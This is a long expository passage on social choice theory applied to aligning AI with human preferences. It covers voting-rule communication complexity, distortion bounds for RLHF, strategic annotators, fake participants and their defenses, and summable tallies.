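Even if a developer draws a random sample and everyone in it answers honestly, the answers may lack information the developer needs. Someone who picks one response over another shows which one they prefer, but not how strongly.

### How much each voter has to convey

The communication complexity of a voting rule is the number of bits that voters must send, in the worst case, to determine the winner when they are questioned as efficiently as possible. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) derives bounds for most of the familiar rules. A voter needs about 7 bits to name one of 100 alternatives, but about 525 to rank them all, because there are 100 factorial possible rankings.

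STV falls in between, because officials can question voters in stages. Everyone first names a favorite. After each elimination, only the voters who backed the eliminated alternative have to name another. In the original nine-voter profile, this takes nine answers, then one more from each of the two voters who backed Warn. When j alternatives remain, at most n/j of the n voters back the one in last place. With 100 alternatives, voters therefore give at most 4.7 names each on average.

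Conitzer and Sandholm left open whether a cleverer method could do much better for STV. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) proved that none can when the number of alternatives is large. The proof uses a huge collection of profiles that all elect the same winner. Any two of them can be mixed, by taking some voters from one and the rest from the other, so that the winner changes. If two profiles in the collection produced the same messages, every mixture of them would too, and the method would give the wrong winner for some mixture. Each profile in the collection must therefore produce different messages.

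| Rule | Growth in bits per voter | Bits per voter for 100 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | log m | 7 |
| STV, if preferences follow a known line | log m | 10 |
| STV | (log m)² | 31 |
| Borda, Copeland, Ranked Pairs | m log m | 525 |

The second row is low because a voter whose favorite has been eliminated only has to say whether their next choice is to the left or right.

This order has little to do with how hard the rules are to compute. Borda needs almost no computation but requires as much communication from voters as any rule in the table. De Panafieu and colleagues argue that communication matters more in practice than computation, because it burdens voters, who may give up or answer carelessly. They also admit that questioning in stages is unrealistic for large political elections, since voters would have to stay online or keep coming back.

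These bounds apply to methods that always find the exact winner. A developer who accepts a small risk of error can ask each person for one comparison, a single bit, and combine the answers of many people. The combined answers are enough to estimate Borda scores, which are only win rates, but they don't show how strongly anyone feels.

### The same answers from different populations

Imagine two towns of 100 people, North and South, and two responses, Answer and Decline. Each response has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person. Each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, in which someone with utility u prefers y to y′ with probability σ(β × (u(y) − u(y′))). Here β measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities, unlike the β in RLHF, which sets how hard the developer trains. With β = 5, a person picks the better response 99 percent of the time if the two are worth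 1 and 0 to them, but only 62 percent of the time if they are worth 0.1 and 0.

| | 20 people | 80 people | Comparisons won by Answer | Total welfare from Answer | Total welfare from Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Answer 1, Decline 0 | Answer 0, Decline 0.1 | 50% | 20 | 8 |
| South | Answer 0, Decline 1 | Answer 0.1, Decline 0 | 50% | 8 | 20 |

(For the split to be exactly even, the milder utility has to be 0.1007.)

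The two towns give the same answers, even though the best response in North is the worst in South. A person with a strong preference cares ten times as much as one with a mild preference, but moves the win rate only about four times as much, because nobody can choose a response more than 100 percent of the time. Recruiting more people from either town only produces more even splits. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises whenever the curve linking utility differences to choices is not a straight line.

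The example assumes that one person's utility can be added to another's. Someone who rejects comparing utility between people, or who thinks everyone's preference should count equally however strong it is, would call both towns tied and see nothing missing. But developers who want to maximize average satisfaction need the missing information.

### How much welfare can be lost

To measure the loss, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapt a concept from voting theory. Write avg(x) for the average utility of response x across the population. The distortion of a method f is the largest value, over all possible populations, of

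(highest avg(x) of any response x) / (avg of what f chooses),

given unlimited comparisons to learn from. A method that always finds the best response has a distortion of 1. A distortion of 2.5 means that in the worst population, people get 40 percent of the welfare they could have had.

If each person gives one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

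The proof extends the example of North. About 20 percent of people love one special response and care for no other, while everyone else gets a utility of 0.1 from each response except the special one. People split evenly on every pair of responses, so the data don't show which response is special. The special response has an average utility of 0.2, but a method that guesses will usually pick one with an average of 0.08.

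Standard preference training ranks responses as the Borda rule does. Gölz and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of the formula above. For large β, its distortion is at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable minimum.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for Borda |
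|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as people's choices become more reliable. People make more mistakes when choosing between responses they value about equally, so their mistakes provide information about how strongly they prefer one response to another. A population that never makes mistakes provides none of this information.

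Both bounds come from the shape of the curve σ. If win rates were a linear function of utilities, they would depend only on average utilities, and the comparisons would reveal the best response. But σ is steep near zero and then flattens out. The formula for the minimum is the slope of σ at zero divided by the slope of the straight line joining its values at 0 and β. The argument for Borda approximates σ by a straight line twice, so its bound has a square.

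The drift penalty can make the loss of welfare far worse. Suppose β = 10 and there are 10,000 people. All but five value response c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while the other five value b at 1 and a and c at 0. If a and b are each compared almost only with c, then in a million comparisons each, a wins about 370 times and b about 550, because the five people who value b almost always choose it. The reward model therefore scores b above a. Suppose also that the starting model almost never produces c, and the penalty stops training from changing that. Training then favors b over a, although a gives about 200 times as much welfare. In general, this loss can grow exponentially with β.

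That example requires the compared responses to be very different from what the starting model writes. Developers often draw those responses from the model itself, and for that case Gölz and colleagues prove only the milder lower bound. Their results describe worst cases and don't measure how much welfare deployed systems lose.

### A lottery that no alternative beats

A different voting rule, called maximal lotteries, achieves the minimum distortion exactly. It draws a response at random, with probabilities chosen so that no single response or other lottery over responses beats this lottery on average. One lottery beats another on average if a response drawn from the first has a positive expected majority margin over a response drawn from the second.

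In the original nine-voter profile, Warn beats both rivals, so the maximal lottery picks it every time. In the cyclic profile, Answer beats Warn by 5, Warn beats Decline by 3, and Decline beats Answer by 1. No single response is safe, but this lottery is:

| Response | Probability | Average margin of the lottery against it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 3/9 | (−5 × 1 + 1 × 5) / 9 = 0 |
| Warn | 1/9 | (5 × 3 − 3 × 5) / 9 = 0 |
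| Decline | 5/9 | (−1 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 9 = 0 |

In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Decline gets the highest probability even though Borda and Kemeny both elect Answer. Only Warn beats Decline, and Warn has a low probability because it loses heavily to Answer.

We can find a maximal lottery by solving a linear program. The unknowns are the m probabilities and a number v, and we maximize v while keeping the lottery's average margin against every response at least v. Computers solve linear programs in polynomial time, so this rule handles cycles without the NP-hard search that Kemeny requires.

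A language model can produce too many responses to list in a program, so Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to the model as a whole. It trains the model to write responses that people would prefer to those of an opponent, which is another version of the same model. If training reaches the equilibrium of this game, no rival within the permitted distance of the starting model beats the trained model on average. Because this includes the rival with the highest welfare, a single use of the straight-line approximation gives the optimal bound. Gölz and colleagues prove that the bound holds for any starting model and any way the developer chooses the pairs to compare.

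Even the optimal method cannot distinguish North from South. A maximal lottery also gives different users different answers to the same question, which is more suitable for poem requests than for questions about drug doses. Exact duplicates of a response don't distort the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can change it, no matter how similar they are.

A developer that knows something about its users can do better by treating them differently. If half the users want only a and half want only b, every lottery gives an average utility of 1/2, but giving each half its favorite gives 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how to achieve the optimal bound for many overlapping groups at once with one comparison per user. For each group, the paper compares its method with the best lottery for that group.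 The number of users needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

One experiment tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and held-out ratings to measure welfare. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Both are far below the high distortion that theory allows, but coffee is a much easier case than collective ethics. Serving groups separately also doesn't help when everyone has to live under the same policy.

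### What a slightly richer question buys

Asking each person to compare two responses once can't distinguish a town where everyone is indifferent from a town where half the people strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, because the answers split evenly in both. Asking each person twice can, because people with strong preferences repeat their answer, while indifferent people change theirs half the time.

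Asking everyone the same question a second time still doesn't distinguish North from South. If each person's answers vary independently, 31 percent of people in each town choose Answer both times and 31 percent choose Decline both times. Asking a third time distinguishes the towns, because 24 percent of people in North choose Answer all three times, compared with 19 percent in South.

Collecting more answers from each person helps only if the method uses the fact that they came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to Borda and maximal lotteries when people give several comparisons each, because those rules depend only on overall win rates. Preference datasets often omit annotators' identifiers, so developers who use them can't tell which answers came from the same person.

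Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic result in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. They model a voter's utility for a response as a weighted sum of the response's d features, as in a linear reward model, but with separate weights θ for each voter. Under their assumptions, one comparison per voter is enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

Suppose the developer picks comparisons at random, so that the difference between the two responses is equally likely to point in any direction in feature space. A voter prefers the first response whenever this difference points more toward θ than away from it. If the differences the voter doesn't approve of are counted as zero, the average over all comparisons is c × θ by symmetry, where c depends only on d. The developer can therefore average across voters, divide by c and obtain the population's average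 θ. The response that scores highest with these average weights also has the highest average utility.

This does not contradict the example of North and South, because Ge and colleagues assume that every voter's θ has length 1. No voter can then care ten times as much as another overall, which rules out both towns. They also assume that the developer can write a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. The comparisons don't show how strongly each voter cares, so the method relies on the assumption that all voters care equally. One can accept this assumption as a principle of equal treatment without believing that it describes people accurately.

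Even under these assumptions, one comparison per voter can't show how unequal the outcome is. If half the voters have weights θ and the other half have weights −θ, every comparison splits evenly, whatever θ is. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per voter are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. One graded comparison per voter, in which voters say whether they prefer a response by more than a set amount, is also enough for almost any choice of that amount. A developer who knows the full distribution can take inequality into account, for example by choosing a response worth 2 to everyone over one with the same average that is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest.

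Another option is to show people three responses and ask for the best. Suppose two of them word the same answer differently, so that anyone who likes one likes the other, and the third is unrelated. People can split evenly on all three pairs, as they would with three unrelated responses. But when they choose among all three, the two wordings divide their supporters and get about 25 percent each, while the third gets 50. Three unrelated responses would get a third each. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal such correlations when utilities follow a bell-shaped distribution, and argues for best-of-three questions. These questions would give developers some evidence about which responses are near-duplicates without requiring them to define a distance between texts.

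Asking people to pick the best of three options does not always reveal the mix of voters in a population. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) gives an example with four alternatives in which two different mixtures of two kinds of voter produce identical answers to every two-way and three-way comparison. The paper's method for recovering the mixture works only when the kinds of voter differ enough in a precise mathematical sense.

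Rough ratings can also reveal more than full rankings. *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, by Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, assumes that each voter's utilities for m alternatives add up to 1. A full ranking takes on the order of m log m bits, and even the best voting rule based on rankings can have a distortion that grows roughly with √m. Asking voters for approximate utilities for their favorites takes only about m log log m bits and keeps the distortion below a fixed constant. Most of the bits in a ranking record the order of alternatives that the voter hardly cares about.

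If a developer knew everyone's preferences, maximizing total welfare would be computationally easy in the linear model. Wojtowicz and colleagues represent all of a deployed model's effects on people's welfare as a single vector, with one entry per feature. Each person's welfare is the sum of those entries weighted by that person's preferences, so maximizing the total is a linear problem over a convex set. The difficulty is in learning the preferences, and in whether a fixed list of features can describe them.

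### Answers that change, and answers that a model predicts

All these results assume that people have stable preferences to reveal. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants saw the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

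That last finding fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which people answer less consistently when a choice is close. But the model treats every change of answer as a sign of weak preference, and a person may also change an answer because of mood, inattention or further thought. Averaging repeated answers removes the effect of mood, but it would be a mistake to remove the effect of further thought as well, since a considered second answer may be the better guide to what someone values.

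Developers could save people's time by having a language model predict their answers, as agents that deliberate for people must do when an interview doesn't cover a question. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and tried to answer questions from the General Social Survey as that person would. It matched about 69 percent of the person's answers. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81 percent of their own answers, so the model did 85 percent as well as the people themselves. It did 71 percent as well when it knew only a person's demographics. Most of its accuracy therefore came from knowing what kind of person was answering, and the rest came from the interview.

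Results were worse in a harder test by Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025). They used extensive earlier survey answers from members of a US panel to build "digital twins" of them, then compared the twins with the people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's, and the twins were more accurate for educated, higher-income and politically moderate participants.

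A model can have a high match rate and a low correlation, because if it always gives the most common answer, it will often be right without capturing how people differ. This is a serious defect in a substitute for voting, because a vote has to settle disagreements. Simulating a million people instead of a thousand would not fix it, because the model would make the same kinds of mistakes about all of them.

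More capable models have been released since both studies, and they may well predict people's answers better. Developers will still need real answers to check the predictions against, and even a perfect model of someone who changes one moral judgment in ten could not match every reply.

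## Strategic answers, organised groups and fake participants

People who know their answers will shape an AI system have a reason to distort them, and people who want extra influence may answer many times under different names. One dishonest person hardly matters in a large population, but an organized group matters however large the population is. Cheap AI now lets one person imitate such a group.

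### One voter who gains by lying

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that under almost any voting rule, a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. The theorem covers every rule that uses no chance, accepts all possible rankings and has at least three alternatives that can win. Under such a rule, there is some profile in which a voter gains by lying, unless one fixed voter always gets their favorite among those alternatives. Theorists call a rule strategyproof if no voter can ever gain this way.

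The Borda rule is easy to exploit. Suppose three people choose between Answer, Warn, Decline and a fourth alternative, Refer, in which the assistant gives only the number of a poison helpline.

| Voter | Best (3 points) | Second (2) | Third (1) | Worst (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warn | Answer | Refer | Decline |
| 2 | Answer | Warn | Refer | Decline |
| 3 | Answer | Warn | Decline | Refer |

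Answer wins with 8 points to Warn's 7. If voter 1 moves Answer from second place to last, Answer drops to 6 points and Warn wins with 7. Voter 1 doesn't think Answer is the worst alternative, but gains by ranking it last.

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) shows that producing a collective ranking instead of a single winner mostly fails to prevent strategic answers, even though a ranking can give everybody something. Lederer assumes that voters want the collective ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs as possible. With three alternatives, the Kemeny rule is then strategyproof, given a suitable way of breaking ties. But with five or more alternatives and an even number of voters, no rule that treats all voters alike and respects unanimous preferences is strategyproof. The same is true with four alternatives when the number of voters is a multiple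 of four. A computer search settled the smallest cases, and a proof assistant checked the whole theorem.

Voters can sometimes gain a lot by lying. Ten alternatives make 45 pairs, and for some sets of votes under the Kemeny rule, an honest voter gets their way on only one pair but could get at least 35 by lying. The least manipulable rule Lederer examines orders alternatives by the worst place any voter gives them, which limits the gain to a factor of eight. That rule might suit a committee, but among a million people, nearly every alternative will probably be somebody's last choice, leaving the rule little basis for ordering them.

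These worst cases don't show how often lying helps a voter. In the original nine-voter profile, Warn wins under Borda with 11 points to 8 each for the others. If the three voters who want Decline all put Warn last, Warn falls to 8 and Answer rises to 11, so those three voters get the alternative they like least. To gain by lying, a voter needs a fair idea of how everyone else will vote. Some researchers hoped that finding a successful lie would also take too much computation, but this has proved a weak defense because NP-hardness concerns only the hardest profiles, and simple search methods succeed on many others.

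### Why groups keep their influence

One vote decides a contest between two options only if the other votes are tied or almost tied. Suppose there are n voters and the true support for one side is equally likely to be any value from 45 to 55 percent. The chance of an exact tie is then about 10/n, which is 1 in 100,000 for a million voters and 1 in 100 million for a billion. Few people would bother to plan a dishonest answer when it is so unlikely to change the result.

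A coordinated group does not face this drop. Suppose a million people vote by plurality, and 20,000 of them (2 percent) like Warn best and Decline second. Those 20,000 agree to vote for Decline.

| Situation | Answer | Decline | Warn | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-point lead, honest votes | 430,000 | 420,000 | 150,000 | Answer |
| 1-point lead, group switches | 430,000 | 440,000 | 130,000 | Decline |
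| 5-point lead, honest votes | 450,000 | 400,000 | 150,000 | Answer |
| 5-point lead, group switches | 450,000 | 420,000 | 130,000 | Answer |

The winners would be the same with a billion voters and the same percentages. The result depends on the 20,000 coordinating. If each of them instead tossed a coin between Answer and Decline, they would typically shift the lead by only about 140 votes.

Under the Borda rule, a group has more influence when there are more alternatives. With ten alternatives, a voter who moves the leader from second place to last takes eight points off its score, so the same 20,000 people can remove 160,000 points.

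Turnout can increase a group's influence even more than tactical voting does, without any member having to lie. If every member of the group and 1 percent of everyone else respond to an open consultation, the group supplies 20,000 of the 29,800 responses, or 67 percent.

### Strategic annotators

RLHF relies on far fewer people than an election, so each person has more influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), shows what one annotator can do in a small example where two annotators judge two responses. The first cares only about detail and the second only about, say, warmth.

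| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to first annotator | Value to second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blunt | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

A method that maximizes total welfare picks Balanced, which is worth 1 in total, compared with 0.75 for Blunt. If the first annotator answers as if they disliked warmth as much as they like detail, Balanced appears worthless to them. Its apparent total falls to 0.5, so the method picks Blunt. The first annotator gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

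Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that for one recently proposed training method, a single strategic annotator can in the worst case reduce everyone's average welfare almost to zero by exaggerating about a feature nobody cares about.

With n annotators, a strategyproof method, which fully protects against strategic answers, can guarantee at most 1/n of the best achievable welfare. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. For example, suppose a method always follows one annotator, whose favorite response is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while another response is worth almost 1 to everybody. With ten annotators, average welfare is then 0.1 instead of nearly 1.

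Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection against lying. Their method estimates each annotator's weights separately and uses the median weight for each feature. If five annotators' weights for detail are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3, and the last annotator can't raise it by pretending theirs is 500. The researchers prove that the possible gain from lying shrinks as each annotator answers more questions, provided the developer can vary every feature independently of the others.

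The guarantee on welfare is less comforting. With d features and s answers from each of n annotators, the loss is at most on the order of

√(d/n) + n × √(d/s).

The second term grows with the number of annotators. With 1,000 annotators, it becomes small only when each gives well over a million answers, though the bound may be loose. The first term relies on the median being close to the mean, which it isn't in a town like North, where 80 people mildly prefer Decline and 20 strongly prefer Answer. The median therefore favours Decline, although Answer gives two and a half times as much total welfare.

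### Using chance to remove the incentive

Rules that involve chance can be strategyproof without giving one fixed person all the power. Gibbard (1977) showed in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over simpler rules. In each simpler rule, either only one voter affects the result or only two alternatives can win. The best-known example is random dictatorship, which picks one voter at random and adopts that person's favorite.

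Another such rule draws a voter and a pair of alternatives at random, and adopts whichever of the two the voter prefers. Nobody can gain by lying, because a voter's answer can only decide between the two alternatives drawn. In the original nine-voter profile, this lottery picks Warn with probability 11/27 and Answer and Decline with probability 8/27 each, in proportion to their Borda points. Voters can therefore gain by lying when the highest Borda score wins, but not when the scores set the odds of a lottery.

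Language models also choose their responses partly by chance. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if rewards are linear and the training questions resemble those the model will face, a model fitted to pooled labels has the same average effect on each person's welfare as asking a random annotator to settle each question. If annotators always picked the response they preferred, none of them could gain by lying. But real choices are noisy, so someone with a mild preference, who would honestly pick a response 62 percent of the time, can exaggerate by picking it every time. If the developer then trains the model hard toward the highest-scoring response, the model's choice no longer works like a lottery, and people can manipulate the result.

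To estimate how much welfare is lost under random dictatorship, Wojtowicz and colleagues compared it with a model that maximizes total welfare, using preferences fitted to four sets of real human choices.

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who should get a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
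| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% | 0.41 |

A margin of 0.60 means that people split 80 to 20 on an average question. The loss is greatest where people disagree most, which is also where they have most reason to lie. In the worst case the loss has no limit, because a random dictator will usually follow a mild majority against a small group that cares intensely. These figures measure only the loss caused by protecting against strategic answers. The experiment did not measure how much damage strategic annotators would do without that protection.

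Other methods allow some manipulation but limit what it can achieve. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents a method for groups that each want the model to give their favorite response as often as possible. Every group does best by naming its true favorite, and the paper bounds what a group can gain by misreporting the rest of its ranking. A developer could also train a neural network to act as the voting rule, penalizing the network whenever a simulated participant gains by lying. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that networks trained this way for auctions can seem safe during training but still let participants gain by lying in ways that a more thorough search finds.

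Honesty is easier to encourage when somebody can check the answers later. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study a navigation service whose users report on traffic. Users who want more influence may overstate their confidence. The service later compares their reports with data from road sensors and gives more weight to the people who were accurate. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is then each user's best policy, and that over T rounds the service's total shortfall against its most accurate user grows only like √T. If the service instead takes the median report, the shortfall can grow in proportion to T. The method depends on a later check against data, which is not available for questions such as whether an assistant should answer questions about drug doses.

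Older methods called peer prediction pay people according to how their answers relate to those of others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such payments can draw out honest opinions when nobody can immediately observe the truth. The survey adds that annotators may also be inattentive or ideologically motivated, and that a platform's contracts help determine who works as an annotator.

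### One person, many names

Gibbard and Satterthwaite assumed a fixed list of voters. Online, one person may be able to register many times, and the results in voting theory are even less encouraging for this problem than for lying.

Vincent Conitzer showed in 2008 how little a voting rule can do if people can freely vote under extra names. Take two alternatives, x and y, and let P(i, j) be the probability that x wins with i votes for x and j for y. If x already has a supporter, that person must not gain by adding another vote, so P(i + 1, j) can't be higher than P(i, j). A new supporter of x must not lose by voting, so it can't be lower either. The same applies to y, so once each side has one vote, further votes change nothing. A rule that treats x and y alike must then give each a probability of one half, even if the vote is 999,999 to 1.

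The result is less bleak if every extra name costs something. Liad Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule for choosing between two alternatives in that case, and proved that its chance of electing the majority's choice approaches certainty as the population grows. That chance stays fairly low, however, if members of a group can share the cost of extra votes. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much it costs to create a convincing fake participant.

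AI has made convincing fake survey participants very cheap. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI respondent passed 99.8 percent of the attention checks that researchers use to catch bots and careless participants, at a cost of about five cents per completed survey. He calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have changed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. So few are enough because polls are small. For example, eleven fake responses can reverse a lead of ten in a sample of 1,000.

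Large consultations are also vulnerable to fake participants. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted more than seven million under invented names. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had never agreed to it.

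Many of those comments repeated the same text, which made them easier to recognize. In a 2026 article in *Science*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and their coauthors warned that swarms of AI agents could avoid such repetition. Each agent could keep a lasting identity, vary its wording and adapt to replies, and together the agents could simulate a public consensus. The article doesn't measure how common such swarms are.

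Rankings of AI models have the same weakness. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site combines their votes into a ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) cites research showing that a few hundred manipulated votes out of 1.7 million can significantly change the top places. Hiding the models' names offers limited protection, because an attacker can often work out which model wrote an answer. The paper itself finds that removing 0.003 percent of the votes, or about one in 33,000, can change the leader.

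### Defenses and their costs

Identity checks make fake participants harder to create, because an attacker needs real people or stolen documents. They also link people's names to their opinions on subjects such as drugs or abortion, which some people will share only anonymously, and they exclude people without the right papers. Cryptographers have designed credentials that let someone prove they are a real person who hasn't answered before, without revealing who they are. These credentials solve much of the privacy problem, but people can still sell them or let an AI system write their answers. Identity checks also don't reduce the influence of 20,000 real people who coordinate their answers.

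Random selection reduces the advantage of organised groups. If organisers draw participants from a reliable register, a group with 2 percent of the population gets about 2 percent of the invitations, however eager its members are, and fake accounts can't get in by signing up. The group regains some of its advantage if its members accept invitations more often than other people do. Random selection also excludes nearly everyone, which gives each person chosen more influence and makes them a better target for bribery or pressure.

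Developers can also limit what each participant can do, by capping the number of votes per account or the length of the messages that AI agents send on people's behalf, since longer messages gave agents more influence. A vote cap does little without an identity check, because an attacker can open more accounts. Platforms can also try to detect and delete suspicious votes, but a filter may delete the votes of honest people who happen to vote alike. When a tiny fraction of the votes decides the leader, a few such mistakes can change the result, just as an attack would.

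Rules that reward agreement across opinion groups reduce the advantage of having more supporters in one group. Anthropic's public constitution used such a rule, multiplying a statement's rates of support in two groups. Suppose each group has 500 members, and a statement has 80 percent support in one and 20 percent in the other, for a score of 0.16. Adding 250 fake supporters to the group that already favours the statement raises the score only to 0.17. The protection disappears if the fakes pass for members of the opposing group, because the score then rises to 0.37. Such rules also let either group block a statement, so hard conflicts stay unresolved.

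All these defenses also give power to whoever runs them. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that designers can bias a result before anyone votes, by giving a say only to their allies, asking loaded questions or choosing a way to combine the answers that suits them. A developer could also set the requirements of an identity check to keep certain people out. Baum argues that society's combined values cannot be used to judge such choices, because the choices determine what the combined values are.

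## Tallies that can be counted in parts and added up

People who distrust election officials can still check a plurality count. Each polling place counts its ballots in front of party observers and publishes the total for each alternative, and anyone can add up these totals to find the winner. Theorists call a voting rule summable if each polling place can report a short tally and the winner depends only on the sum of the tallies. In *Compiling the Votes of a Subelectorate*, Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues argue that voters may be reluctant to accept a rule without this property because they would find the outcome hard to check.

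Publishing local tallies also seems to deter fraud. *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2023) cites a field experiment from Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, in which telling polling station managers that their tallies would be photographed and published substantially reduced manipulation. In Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, the election board announced that the incumbent had won with 52 percent of the vote, but it withheld the polling-station tallies, which showed that he had lost.

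### What a tally has to contain

Some rules need much longer tallies than plurality does. Suppose the nine voters of the original profile share a polling place in an STV election. The polling place publishes its first-choice counts (4 for Answer, 3 for Decline and 2 for Warn) and its counts after eliminating Warn (5 for Decline and 4 for Answer). A second polling place then reports three ballots that rank Warn first, Answer second and Decline third. Across both places, Warn has 5 first choices, Answer 4 and Decline 3, so STV eliminates Decline instead of Warn. The three Decline ballots go to Warn, which wins 8 to 4.

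If those three voters had ranked Decline, Answer, Warn, as they did after changing their minds, the first polling place would have published the same numbers. But their ballots would have gone to Answer, which would have won seven to five. The published numbers don't include how the nine voters divide between Answer and Warn once Decline is eliminated.

Chevaleyre and colleagues make this precise. Write P + R for the ballots in P and R together. Two collections of n ballots, P and Q, are equivalent under a voting rule f if

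f(P + R) = f(Q + R) for every collection R of further ballots.

A summary must distinguish collections of ballots that are not equivalent, but it may treat equivalent ones alike. The compilation complexity of f is the number of bits in the shortest such summary. If the possible collections of n ballots fall into g equivalence classes, the compilation complexity is log₂ g, rounded up.

Under plurality, two collections are equivalent when every alternative has the same number of first choices in both. Under Borda, every alternative must have the same score. Copeland, Ranked Pairs and Kemeny use only the pairwise results and always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. Under any such rule, the whole table of pairwise results must match. Suppose one more voter prefers x to y in P than in Q. Some set of further ballots, all with x and y in the top two places, makes x the Condorcet winner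 when added to P and y the Condorcet winner when added to Q, so a single different entry in the table can change the result.

For each set of alternatives that might survive to some stage, STV needs a count of the ballots that rank each member above the rest of the set. Each of the m alternatives belongs to 2^(m−1) sets, so there are m × 2^(m−1) counts.

| Rule | Counts for 10 alternatives | Counts for 20 alternatives | Bits for 1,000 ballots and 10 alternatives |
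|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 10 | 20 | 72 |
| Borda | 10 | 20 | at most 119 |
| Copeland, Ranked Pairs, Kemeny | 90 | 380 | at most 449 |
| STV | 5,120 | 10,485,760 | at least 1,390 |

Some of these counts are redundant. The two counts for each pair add up to the number of ballots, so 45 counts and that total are enough for a pairwise table of ten alternatives. Removing redundant counts in the same way still leaves about 4,100 for STV. With m alternatives and a very large number of ballots n, the number of bits needed grows as m log n for plurality, m log(mn) for Borda and m² log n for the pairwise rules, but at least as fast as 2^m log(n/2^m) for STV. *Compilation Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, by Xia and Conitzer, later repaired small errors in the proofs for Borda and the pairwise rules.

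Polling places have to publish the actual counts, even for a rule like Copeland that looks only at who won each pair. Suppose x beats y two to one at one polling place, and both voters at another prefer y. Then y wins three to two overall. If x had won three to nothing at the first polling place, x would have won three to two overall, yet a report from there that "x beat y" would have been true in both cases. *Voting Compilation Revisited* (Chevaleyre, Lang and Maudet, 2026) proves that a list of majority winners is never the shortest sufficient summary for a voting rule, because the lists from two polling places don't determine the list for their combined voters.

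### Easy to add but hard to compute

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, but the tallies it requires are short. Anyone can add up the tallies from all the polling places and run a solver on the total, or try to refute the official ranking by finding a better one. Under STV, a computer can find the winner in a few passes through the ballots, but only if it has the ballots or an enormous tally. So how long a rule takes to compute is a poor guide to how easily outsiders can check a count made in many places.

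Young's and Carroll's rules may be bad in both respects. To apply Young's rule, it is enough to know, for each alternative and each set of its rivals, how many ballots rank the alternative below every rival in the set. With ten alternatives, that is again 5,120 counts. Chevaleyre and colleagues conjecture that no shorter summary is enough, and they make a similar conjecture for Carroll's rule, but they have not proved either.

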